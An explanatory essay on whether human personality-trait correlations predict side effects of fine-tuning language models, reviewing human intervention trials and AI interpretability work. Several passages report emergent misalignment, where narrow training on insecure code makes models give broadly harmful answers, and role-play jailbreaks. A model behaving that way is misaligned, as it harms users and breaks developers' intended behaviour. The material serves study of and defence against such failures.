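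The main objection to common-cause explanations is that a factor may not correspond to anything real. In 2003, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that treating a latent variable, such as a factor, as a cause means assuming it exists independently of the data. Like Molenaar, they warned against using a model of differences between people to explain what happens inside one person.

Wilt agrees that researchers shouldn't assume a factor is a real thing just because an analysis produced it. But some theorists, such as Hans Eysenck and Jeffrey Gray, have traced broad traits to differences in the nervous system. Wilt criticizes Cramer and colleagues for discussing genes but ignoring these theories, which could explain how genes influence behaviour.

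A problem with networks is that their links depend on which traits the researcher includes. If one common cause produces all the traits, and each has a loading of 0.7 on it, the partial correlation between any two is 0.33 when the analysis includes three traits, 0.10 with ten and 0.03 with thirty. In a sample of 200 people, a correlation of 0.10 is hard to tell from zero, so different samples will suggest different networks. In 2017, Miriam Forbes and colleagues reported that networks of depression and anxiety symptoms replicated poorly. Borsboom and colleagues disputed their analysis.

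Forbes and colleagues also objected that partial correlations remove the variance that traits share. Waldorp and Marsman (2020) reply in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* that if this were true, data from a single common cause would give a network with no links. The example with links of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21 shows that such data can produce links.

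Others object that a network of feelings and behaviours leaves out what organises them. Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, argue that a realistic model must also include constructs such as needs. A lonely person may phone friends, join a club and go to parties because all three meet a need for company, and that need looks rather like a common cause of the three behaviours.

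Fried (2021), in *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, criticises both sides for confusing statistical models with theories. Finding that a one-factor model fits doesn't test whether a common cause exists, and drawing a network doesn't test whether one symptom affects another.

The two explanations can also be combined. A factor may account for most of the correlations while a few pairs of traits affect each other directly, or several latent variables may form a network.

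Godfrey Thomson and others proposed another explanation for why intelligence tests correlate, which is that each test draws on many small, unrelated processes and shares some of them with other tests. If two tests each use 100 equally important processes and share 40, their scores correlate at 0.4. Few psychologists accept this explanation, according to van der Maas and colleagues, partly because brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas overlapping processes should make the damage more general. The idea may suit language models better, because a model's internal directions for different traits can overlap.

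### Persona features as a common cause

Researchers can observe and alter a model's activations, so they can look for a common cause of covarying traits instead of inferring one from correlations. They can't easily observe or alter a latent variable in a person.

The best-known candidates for a common cause come from work on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. Several features associated with misaligned characters had become more active. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. We would expect this if the feature were a common cause, though finding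 several features suggests there may be more than one.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for similar directions in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a vector for each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) by subtracting a model's average activations when prompted to avoid the trait from its average when prompted to show it. They then fine-tuned the models on many data sets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated with the change in the matching trait at 0.76 to 0.97, and with changes in the other traits at 0.34 to 0.86. Movement along one vector therefore gives some information about the other traits, but less than it would if a single common cause made the vectors almost interchangeable.

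*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, describes a broader candidate for a common cause. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played hundreds of roles. The activations varied most with how closely the role resembled the ordinary assistant. Keeping them within their normal range on this axis cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by roughly half. Drifting away from the assistant may therefore cause some of these answers, but the rest probably have other causes.

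### Holding the candidate fixed

Fine-tuning on warmth changes whatever helps the model reproduce the examples, not only warmth. This might include a general "friend" persona. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the spillover to other traits could have come from a shift in a common cause or from direct effects of the target trait.

To find out, researchers could train a model to be warmer while holding the candidate feature at its original level. If r is the feature's direction (with length 1), h is an activation during training and h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, they would replace h at each step:

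h ← h − (h·r)r + (h₀·r)r

This replaces the activation's current component along r with the original one. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for errors, using a persona feature as the candidate cause.

| Experiment | The feature causes both warmth and errors | Warmth leads directly to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Train for warmth | Errors rise | Errors rise |
| Train for warmth, feature held fixed | Errors stay about the same | Errors rise |
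| Train for warmth, random direction held fixed | Errors rise | Errors rise |
| Strengthen the feature without training | Warmth and errors rise | Little change in either |

The comparison is fair only if warmth rises equally in both kinds of training, because otherwise errors might stay low just because the model never became warm. If warmth rose by the same amount in both, and errors rose by 7 points in normal training but by 2 with the feature fixed, the feature would account for about 70% of the spillover.

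Helena Casademunt and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They trained models on insecure code while removing activation directions linked to misalignment. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to ten times less often. Much of the spillover therefore seems to have depended on the removed directions. But the researchers removed several directions at once, so the result is stronger evidence for a small set of common causes than for a single one.

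In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful training misalign a model through the same internal mechanism. They extracted a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and removed it from versions trained on other data, which sharply reduced misalignment in those versions too. However, a direction can be necessary for harmful answers without being what makes a model harmful. Strengthening the direction in an unmodified model and checking which behaviours appear helps to rule out that possibility.

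Chen and colleagues added a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training would shift the model less in that direction, and then removed the vector. The trait increased less than it would have otherwise, which suggests that the vector is part of how fine-tuning produces its own trait. To learn whether training one trait also changes another, researchers would need to train the first while controlling the vector for the second, or a feature that both might share.

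All of these studies concern harmful behaviour, where one villainous character could plausibly explain much of the result. Ordinary traits such as warmth and conscientiousness may share several weaker causes. If so, holding any one cause fixed would remove only part of the spillover.

### Behaviours that prompt one another

A language model writes each word in response to everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier words. A model that apologises in its first reply may defer in its second, because people who apologise often go on to give way, and that deference may lead to further apologies. A model's behaviours within a conversation could therefore form a network much like the one Cramer and colleagues propose for people, with each behaviour affecting later ones through the text.

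The four factors that Baines and colleagues found in conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may reflect early changes in the model's tone that altered the rest of a conversation, as well as differences between users.

Whether one behaviour causes another is easier to test in models than in people, because researchers can edit the conversation. They could delete an apology from the model's first reply, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the model still gives in to the user in its second. If it gives in less often, the apology contributed. If nothing changes, the model's state or the user's messages probably produced both behaviours.

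The same method could help explain why warm models make more errors. Researchers could have a warm model state its answer before writing anything friendly. If the extra errors disappeared, the warm opening was probably causing them, and developers could fix the problem by putting the answer first. If the errors remained, the warm wording could not have caused them, and a change inside the model would be the more likely cause.

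## What changing one trait does to the others: human studies

When a shy student tries to become more outgoing, or developers fine-tune a model for warmth, other traits may change along with the intended one. Psychologists have run many trials in which people work on a trait, or in which a treatment for something else alters their traits. These trials are the closest human evidence on whether changing one trait changes the others.

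### What a study needs to show spillover

Suppose people who take a course in extraversion also become calmer. To show that the calm is spillover from extraversion, a study needs five things:

- A stated target trait. If the course also taught breathing exercises, calm was a target too.
- Scores on all the broad traits, since nobody can find a side effect they didn't measure.
- A control group. People often seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many feel better later whatever they do.
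- Ratings from people who know the participants. Participants know what the course is for and may report the change they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect.
- A follow-up, because a good mood at the end of a course is not a change in a trait.

With these in place, researchers can compute

spillover = (change in the other trait, treated − control) / (change in the target, treated − control)

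Suppose extraversion rises by 0.50 standard deviations with a course and 0.05 without it, while emotional stability rises by 0.20 with the course and 0.05 without it. The course then adds 0.45 to extraversion and 0.15 to emotional stability, so the spillover is 0.15/0.45, or 33%.

Most human trials are too small to detect whether changing one trait also changes another. Interventions rarely move a trait by more than about half a standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.2 between two traits would then predict a side effect of only 0.1 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/δ² people in each group, which is 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces this to about 580 if scores before and after correlate at 0.8. If a trial with 100 people per group finds no side effect, that is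 therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

### Coaching people to change a trait

*You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) tracked 377 American students for 15 weeks. The students chose which of the Big Five to work on, about two each, and rated themselves on all five every week. They also picked weekly challenges, such as introducing themselves to someone new. Students who completed more challenges for extraversion, conscientiousness or emotional stability gained more on that trait. Completing challenges did not reliably raise agreeableness, and completing openness challenges predicted slightly less growth in openness.

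The gains were small. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester. At the start of the study, extraversion correlated at 0.33 with emotional stability and at 0.08 to 0.20 with the other three traits. If changes followed these correlations, the same student would gain about 0.06 standard deviations in emotional stability and less in the other three.

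The challenges also mixed traits. Nobody can practise "stop feeling angry", so the challenges for emotional stability included exercise and seeking company. One conscientiousness challenge was to lead a group project or help plan a social event. A student who did this was also practising extraversion, so a rise in extraversion would not be spillover. The study had no control group either.

Hudson and Fraley's earlier paper, *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), reports two randomised experiments of 16 weeks each. In one, people who set themselves weekly goals changed more than the control group in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The other did not reproduce this result.

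The largest coaching trial comes closest to having all five features. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, gave 1,523 people a smartphone app with a chatbot that coached them for three months. Each person chose one trait to raise or lower. Their self-ratings changed more than those of people on a one-month waiting list. After coaching, those who wanted to raise a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher, and those who wanted to lower one, 0.58 lower. These changes were still there three months later. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (0.35), but the decreases they reported were not significant (−0.22). Demand effects may therefore explain part of the self-reported change, but probably not all of it, unless the participants had told their friends what to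 look for.

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) used the same trial to examine which parts of each trait had changed, in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*. They analysed the 552 people who completed the questionnaire at the end, about 36% of those who started. The next table gives the changes in self-ratings, in standard deviations.

| Goal | Part of the trait | After coaching | Three months later |
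|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted (110 people) | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Energy | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| More conscientious (140 people) | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organisation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Less neurotic (168 people) | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Volatile moods | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |

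People who wanted to be more extraverted mostly became more sociable. Their assertiveness and energy, which are also parts of extraversion, did not change significantly. If coaching had worked by raising extraversion as a common cause, all three parts should have risen in proportion to their loadings. Olaru and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold for any of the three traits tested, most clearly for extraversion. Many people in this group were single and wanted to meet people, so they may simply have practised what they cared about. If so, practising one part of a trait still did little for the rest of it. If change barely spreads from sociability to assertiveness, there is little reason to expect it to spread much to a separate trait such as agreeableness.

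An earlier two-week trial described by Olaru and colleagues had a similar result. People chose to be coached by text message in either self-discipline or openness to new activities, and each group gained more on the quality it had chosen than on the other.

Some effects of the coaching didn't depend on the goal. People became more comfortable with themselves even when they were working on a trait other than neuroticism. For seven of the nine parts in the table, some questionnaire items also changed more than others among people with different goals. These people used the same app and did similar exercises in self-reflection, so general effects of being coached may explain such changes better than spillover from the chosen trait. For models, the control adapter described earlier is the counterpart of a placebo.

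Some of the changes may be in how people answer rather than in their personality. In the extraversion group, agreement with "has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on a 5-point scale, but no other assertiveness item changed, so these people may have come to understand the word "assertive" differently. Likewise, the neuroticism group's depression score fell because people reported feeling more optimistic and secure, although they did not report being sad less often.

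More recent work confirms that coaching can change the trait a person chooses to work on. *A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) combined seven intervention studies and found an average change of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.43. The effects were clearest for extraversion (0.38) and conscientiousness (0.31). But this analysis pools only the traits people were trying to change, so it doesn't show whether their other traits changed.

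*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in younger and older adults* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned some participants to a waiting list. Emotional stability and extraversion each improved by about the same amount in younger and older adults. The training targeted both traits, so neither change counts as spillover from the other. The researchers also doubt whether a psychological treatment can be limited to one ingredient, as a drug can.

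### Therapy and antidepressants

Patients' personality traits change during therapy, even though therapists usually aim to relieve a disorder rather than change a trait. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies, most of them clinical. Trait scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. Neuroticism changed most, followed by extraversion. The review found that the type of therapy made little difference, but that patients with anxiety disorders changed most and those in treatment for substance use changed least.

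*Personality Change Through Arts Education* criticises this estimate because most of the studies did not randomly assign people to treatment, and because journals may have favoured positive results. But Roberts and colleagues found similar increases in the experimental studies, so weak designs are unlikely to explain the whole effect. A 2024 review by Juchem and colleagues, *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, also linked successful treatment to lower neuroticism and higher conscientiousness, but the evidence was sparse.

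Therapy seems to improve several traits together. This is weak evidence that changing one trait changes another, because a therapist may work on several at once by encouraging a patient to worry less, see more people and keep appointments. Different therapies also have similar results, which fits a shared cause such as better mood. A depressed person may describe herself as anxious and withdrawn, then return to her usual answers when the depression lifts.

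Tang and colleagues (2009) tested the mood explanation by giving 240 people with depression the drug paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations in the placebo group, but neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and extraversion hardly changed. Paroxetine had larger effects on both traits, even after the researchers adjusted for improvement in depression. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* likewise reports that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did after adjusting for psychological symptoms (p = 0.01).

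Better mood alone is therefore not enough to produce these changes. But paroxetine isn't aimed at a particular trait, and it may act on neuroticism and extraversion separately. It may also change these traits only in people who have a disorder. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a related drug in healthy relatives of people with depression and found no major effect on neuroticism, although their scores were already fairly low.

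### Psilocybin

Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, became a candidate for changing a single trait when MacLean and colleagues (2011) pooled two placebo-controlled trials in healthy volunteers and reported that openness was higher 14 months after a high dose. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that the original trial found no significant effect on its own, and that a later placebo-controlled trial found a rise in conscientiousness instead.

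In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, Erritzoe and colleagues (2018) gave psilocybin with psychological support to 20 people with treatment-resistant depression. Three months later, neuroticism had fallen, extraversion and openness had risen, and agreeableness had not changed. The study had no control group, so recovery from depression and participants' expectations could explain all of these changes.

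*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023) compares the two treatments in people with depression. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one treatment and measured their traits again after six weeks.

| Trait | Change with psilocybin | Change with escitalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.63 | −0.38 |
| Disagreeableness | −0.47 | −0.26 |
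| Impulsivity | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Introversion | −0.38 | Not significant |
| Openness | +0.23 | +0.28 |

The two drugs work very differently but produced similar profiles of personality change, and *Catalyst for change* (2025) reports no significant difference between them. In both groups, disagreeableness changed about 70% as much as neuroticism did. Agreeableness and emotional stability correlate at 0.36 in the meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues, so the traits moved together more than their correlation across people would suggest, though the comparison is rough because the coefficients may not be on the same scale. We would expect this pattern if recovery from depression, or a more favourable view of oneself, affected every trait directly.

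Psilocybin's effects on personality look much smaller when compared with a placebo. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026), people who took 10 or 25 mg of psilocybin did not differ meaningfully from the placebo group on the Big Five after 8 or 85 days. Conscientiousness fell significantly in the placebo group by day 85. It also fell in the 10 mg group, and without the placebo group, a reader might have attributed that fall to psilocybin.

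### Traits that change together over years

Traits also change without any intervention. If people who become more extraverted over the years also tend to become more open, the two traits show correlated change. *Basic or Adaptation* tracked people's scores on the Big Five and on agency, the tendency to be assertive and dominant. People whose agency increased more than average also tended to increase more in extraversion (0.90), openness (0.93), conscientiousness (0.50) and agreeableness (0.49).

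These figures also limit how weakly changes in the Big Five can be related to each other. If changes in one variable correlate at a and b with changes in two others, the correlation between those two must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For extraversion and openness, the lower limit on the correlation between changes is 0.90 × 0.93 − √(0.19 × 0.135) = 0.68. The levels of the two traits correlate at 0.43 in the meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues, which corrected for measurement error, so changes in the traits seem to go together even more closely than their levels do. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the lower limit is −0.51, which is too low to show whether their changes go together.

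The lower limit of 0.68 depends heavily on the two correlations behind it, and would be only 0.28 if both were 0.80. The figure also comes from observing people over time, so it doesn't show that greater extraversion makes anyone more open. Both scores could rise just because people come to describe themselves more generously. Change spread much less in the coaching trial, where people worked on one trait, so a forecaster who used correlated change to predict the effect of training would probably overestimate the spillover.

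### Three ways to change a model

Model developers can run experiments that psychologists can't. They can train hundreds of copies of the same model, randomly assign each copy a trait, and remove an adapter to restore the original. They can also collect enough answers to detect side effects of 0.1 standard deviations. But a training set can involve several traits, as the challenge to plan a social event did.

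In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of raising each Big Five trait in two small, now old models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They prompted the models with example answers, trained one LoRA adapter per trait, and, in Gemma only, steered the activations. A classifier then scored how strongly the answers expressed the target trait, from 0 to 1. The table shows the increases in this score.

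| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompted | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gemma, steered | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

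Handa and colleagues scored only the target trait, so their study can't show spillover between traits, but it did find that side effects depend on the method. Making Gemma more conscientious lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test by 7 percentage points with prompting and 43 with steering, but raised it by 1 point with fine-tuning. In people, by contrast, the type of therapy made little difference to how much traits changed. A forecast for a model therefore needs to account for the method as well as the trait.

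Openness was hard to raise, which Handa and colleagues attribute partly to overlap with conscientiousness. They tried to separate the two in three steps:

1. They kept only the examples that clearly expressed openness.
2. They subtracted the average activations for conscientiousness from those for openness, which gave a contrast direction.
3. They combined this contrast with the original openness direction.

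Even after this procedure, steering raised openness by only 0.10. Handa and colleagues give no score for the original direction, so it is unclear whether the procedure helped. Prompting and fine-tuning didn't raise openness much either. As they point out, the models already sounded open, which left little room for an increase regardless of the overlap.

Subtracting a contrast can also replace one side effect with another. Suppose the openness and conscientiousness directions both have length 1 and a cosine of c, and the original direction and the contrast count equally. The combined direction is then free of conscientiousness only if c = 0.5. If c is 0.8, the combined direction still has a cosine of 0.30 with conscientiousness, so steering would raise both traits. If c is 0.2, the cosine becomes −0.24, and steering for openness would make the model less conscientious. A more reliable method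 is to subtract exactly the part of the openness direction that lies along conscientiousness:

new direction = o − (o·k)k

Here o is the openness direction and k the conscientiousness direction. This removes the overlap inside the model, but only a behavioural test can show whether conscientiousness stays the same.

### What human trials predict for models

Human trials suggest that broader interventions change more traits. Coaching mainly changed what people practised, while treatment for depression often improved several traits together. By analogy, examples that show only chattiness should make a model chattier without making it much more assertive or kind. Examples of a generally excellent assistant could raise several good traits together.

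This prediction is plausible but not firm. The evidence for broad change comes mostly from patients, and models have no equivalent of their recovery. The evidence for narrow change comes largely from one coaching trial in which most people dropped out. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how far untargeted traits move. In the models that Hunter and colleagues trained, they typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, but we can't use the human trials to confirm or rule out that figure.

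The human trials measured broad traits such as extraversion. They did not test whether people who became friendlier also made more factual errors or agreed to more harmful requests, the side effects that worry developers most. Researchers could add such tests to a coaching trial, for example by asking participants to correct a stranger's false belief before and after the coaching.

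## The inference from people to models, premise by premise

A forecaster who uses human correlations to predict the side effects of fine-tuning relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Human traits covary in a stable pattern.
2. That pattern has identifiable causes.
3. Language models share those causes, or have learned the pattern from text.
4. Fine-tuning acts on the part of the model that stores the pattern.

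If all four premises hold, training one trait should shift the others as human personality structure predicts. One of the two ways the third premise could hold is that models learned the pattern from text. The second premise would then hardly matter, but the pattern would be the one writers describe, which may differ from the one in people's behaviour.

The first premise is well supported as a claim about how literate adults differ from one another, though the Tsimane results show that the pattern isn't universal. But the conclusion is about change, and in the coaching trial change barely spread even from sociability to assertiveness.

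### Why human traits go together

Psychologists estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In 2015, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko combined the available studies and found that genetic differences accounted for about 40% of the variance in personality. The estimate was 47% in twin studies and 22% in family and adoption studies.

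The same method works for the link between two traits. Researchers correlate one twin's score on trait A with the other twin's score on trait B. Suppose this correlation is 0.20 in identical twins and 0.10 in fraternal twins. The genetic part of the link is then roughly

2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.20

If A and B correlate at 0.30 within the same person, genes account for about two-thirds of the correlation. The calculation assumes that genetic effects add together and that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins.

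Shinji Yamagata and colleagues (2006) applied this approach to 1,910 pairs of twins from Canada, Germany and Japan. Both the genetic and the environmental correlations gave factors that closely matched the Big Five. However, the "environmental" part of such data also includes people's expectations about which traits belong together. Robert McCrae, Kerry Jang and colleagues (2001) had used ratings by other people to separate these expectations from real experience. They found the five factors in the genetic part and in the part due to expectations, but not in the part due to experience.

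Trait structure also varies with age. Christopher Soto and colleagues (2008) studied online self-descriptions by people aged 10 to 20. Even after correcting for acquiescence, they found that older participants generally distinguished the five traits more clearly, especially agreeableness and conscientiousness. Their personalities may have become more differentiated, or they may have learned to describe themselves more precisely.

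This evidence identifies broad sources of covariation but doesn't explain how they work. Genes might affect two traits separately, or affect one trait that then changes the other. Some of these sources also have closer counterparts in language models than others.

| Source in people | Closest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Genes that affect several traits | Weights inherited from a base model, though these don't build a nervous system |
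| Experience and social roles | Training data, and the jobs developers train the model to do |
| Growing up | Successive stages of training, but only loosely |
| Expectations about which traits belong together | Expectations learned from text |

The source in the last row has the best evidence for a counterpart in models, because the geometry of traits inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct resembles human ratings of fictional characters. Psychologists try to remove this source from their data.

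### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the most developed case for the third premise. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to represent many people and characters, because it has to represent them to predict text well. Post-training, which turns the base model into a product, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

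A strict version of the theory treats fine-tuning as updating probabilities. In an invented example with four kinds of character, organised characters give an organised reply 80% of the time and disorganised ones 20%.

| Character | Before training | After one organised reply | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised and calm | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| Organised and anxious | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Disorganised and calm | 20% | 8% | 0% |
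| Disorganised and anxious | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| **All calm characters** | **50%** | **56%** | **60%** |

In the original cast, being organised and being calm correlate at 0.2. One example raises the probability that the Assistant is organised by 30 points and the probability that it is calm by 6. After many examples, the increases are 50 and 10 points. In both cases the second increase is a fifth of the first. Under these assumptions, that ratio equals the correlation, so a forecaster could use the correlation to predict the spillover.

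The relevant correlation, though, is among the characters that are still likely. By the time a developer fine-tunes an assistant, earlier training has made most characters very unlikely. If nearly all the remaining ones are calm, further examples of organised behaviour can't make the model much calmer. Marks and colleagues also think this strict version is probably too strong for the evidence.

The broader theory has better support, partly because it explains the insecure-code results described earlier. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also found that researchers could detect emotions as accurately in the activations of base models as in those of instruction-tuned models, so post-training didn't create that information. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find mostly the features that fit the theory.

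### The assistant direction

If post-training selects a character, the Assistant should have a place among the other characters inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They subtracted the average activation across 275 roles, from editor to ghost, from the average when the model answered as itself:

assistant direction = mean activation as the Assistant − mean activation across roles

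This direction was close to the largest dimension of variation among the roles, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. The roles also fell in nearly the same order along the largest dimension in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The main dimensions were almost identical in Gemma's base version, although the researchers tested that version on answers the instruction-tuned model had written.

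Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end of the main dimension, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. This dimension looks somewhat like the human stability metatrait, which also combines conscientiousness with calm.

Steering gave a less human pattern. Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models used more words for agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer words for neuroticism, as human correlations predict. But Gemma used fewer words for extraversion and Llama 3.1 70B used fewer for openness, whereas human correlations predict increases in both traits. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on human characters that the base model already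 represents, but its combination of traits is more like a consultant's than that of a generally well-adjusted person.

### Which individual has the traits?

A person's traits belong to one individual, but a single model can play a confident surgeon in one conversation and a nervous intern in the next. It is therefore unclear which character a forecast of the model's traits describes.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. In ordinary chats, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit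 became the more common one. The same weights had learned both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared more often.

The stories contained no AI characters, which the researchers think may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about a helpful woman and her colleague isn't obviously evidence about the Assistant. The language model still adopted more traits from characters who resembled the Assistant, so a forecaster may need to know both the trait and who displays it in the training data.

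According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the assistant direction changes with the language of the conversation. It tends to be closer to the English one in languages with more text on the web. A forecast that works in English may therefore fail in a language with little text online.

The boundary between the Assistant and other characters is blurry. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides whether the user asks a probability question or asks for help poisoning a city's water. The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. But it wrote "heads", which selects the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such tests, the base model typically split close to evenly between the two outcomes. Marks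 and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour.

Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by treating each combination of weights, prompt and language as a separate individual. They would then have to show that a forecast tested on one combination also works for others.

### Where fine-tuning acts

The best evidence for the fourth premise concerns harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Before any harmful training, Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions, called a subspace. Nadaf then removed this subspace during harmful fine-tuning, or added it to the original model.

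| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at high strength | 45.4% |

We would expect this if fine-tuning changes behaviour through a structure the model already has. Nadaf extracted the structure from a model that had already been post-trained, so the result does not show that the structure came from pretraining.

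The change is also harder to locate than the table suggests. In a separate comparison, preventing the weights from changing along the same directions made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), apparently because training can produce the same activations through other changes to the weights. Removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can keep a target trait and remove only its spillover.

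The layers that a developer trains can also change the result. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes experiments on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers, an unsafe persona spread more readily to unfamiliar prompts if those layers were early in the model. The study examined how one persona spreads to new prompts, not to other traits. But if spillover between traits also depends on which layers are trained, two developers could raise warmth by the same amount and get different side effects, and a table of human correlations could not predict the difference.

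### Consistency across situations

The argument also assumes that training produces a trait, which should persist across situations. Psychologists have long debated how far people's traits persist. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above about 0.3 with behaviour in another.

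Averages can be stable even when single actions are not. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, the average over k situations correlates with the average over another k at

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If people's behaviour in one situation correlates at r = 0.3 with their behaviour in another, their average behaviour over 20 situations correlates at about 0.90 with their average over another 20. A trait can therefore predict someone's average behaviour well and a single action badly, so researchers need to test a model in many situations before attributing a trait to it.

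Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *From Representations to Behaviors* by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each Big Five trait, they used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that distinguished opposite reactions to the same situation. They then strengthened or weakened that feature while the model answered the scenarios in TRAIT. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that were high-trait.

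| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

Every trait moved in the intended direction, though openness barely changed. These averages don't show how much the change varied across scenarios, and the table covers only the targeted traits. On a separate test of social skills, steering towards extraversion improved self-expression but worsened attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues find such trade-offs consistent with research on people. But steering towards neuroticism also improved the model's capacity for social warmth, so the match with human research is only loose.

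Prompted personalities seem to depend more on the setting. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) tested chatbots with the same personality prompts in small talk, a refund dispute, joint planning and comforting someone. The differences between high-trait and low-trait chatbots, as rated by an LLM judge, were largest in small talk and planning. Han and colleagues compare this with Whole Trait Theory, which describes a person's trait as a distribution of momentary states that shift with goals and circumstances.

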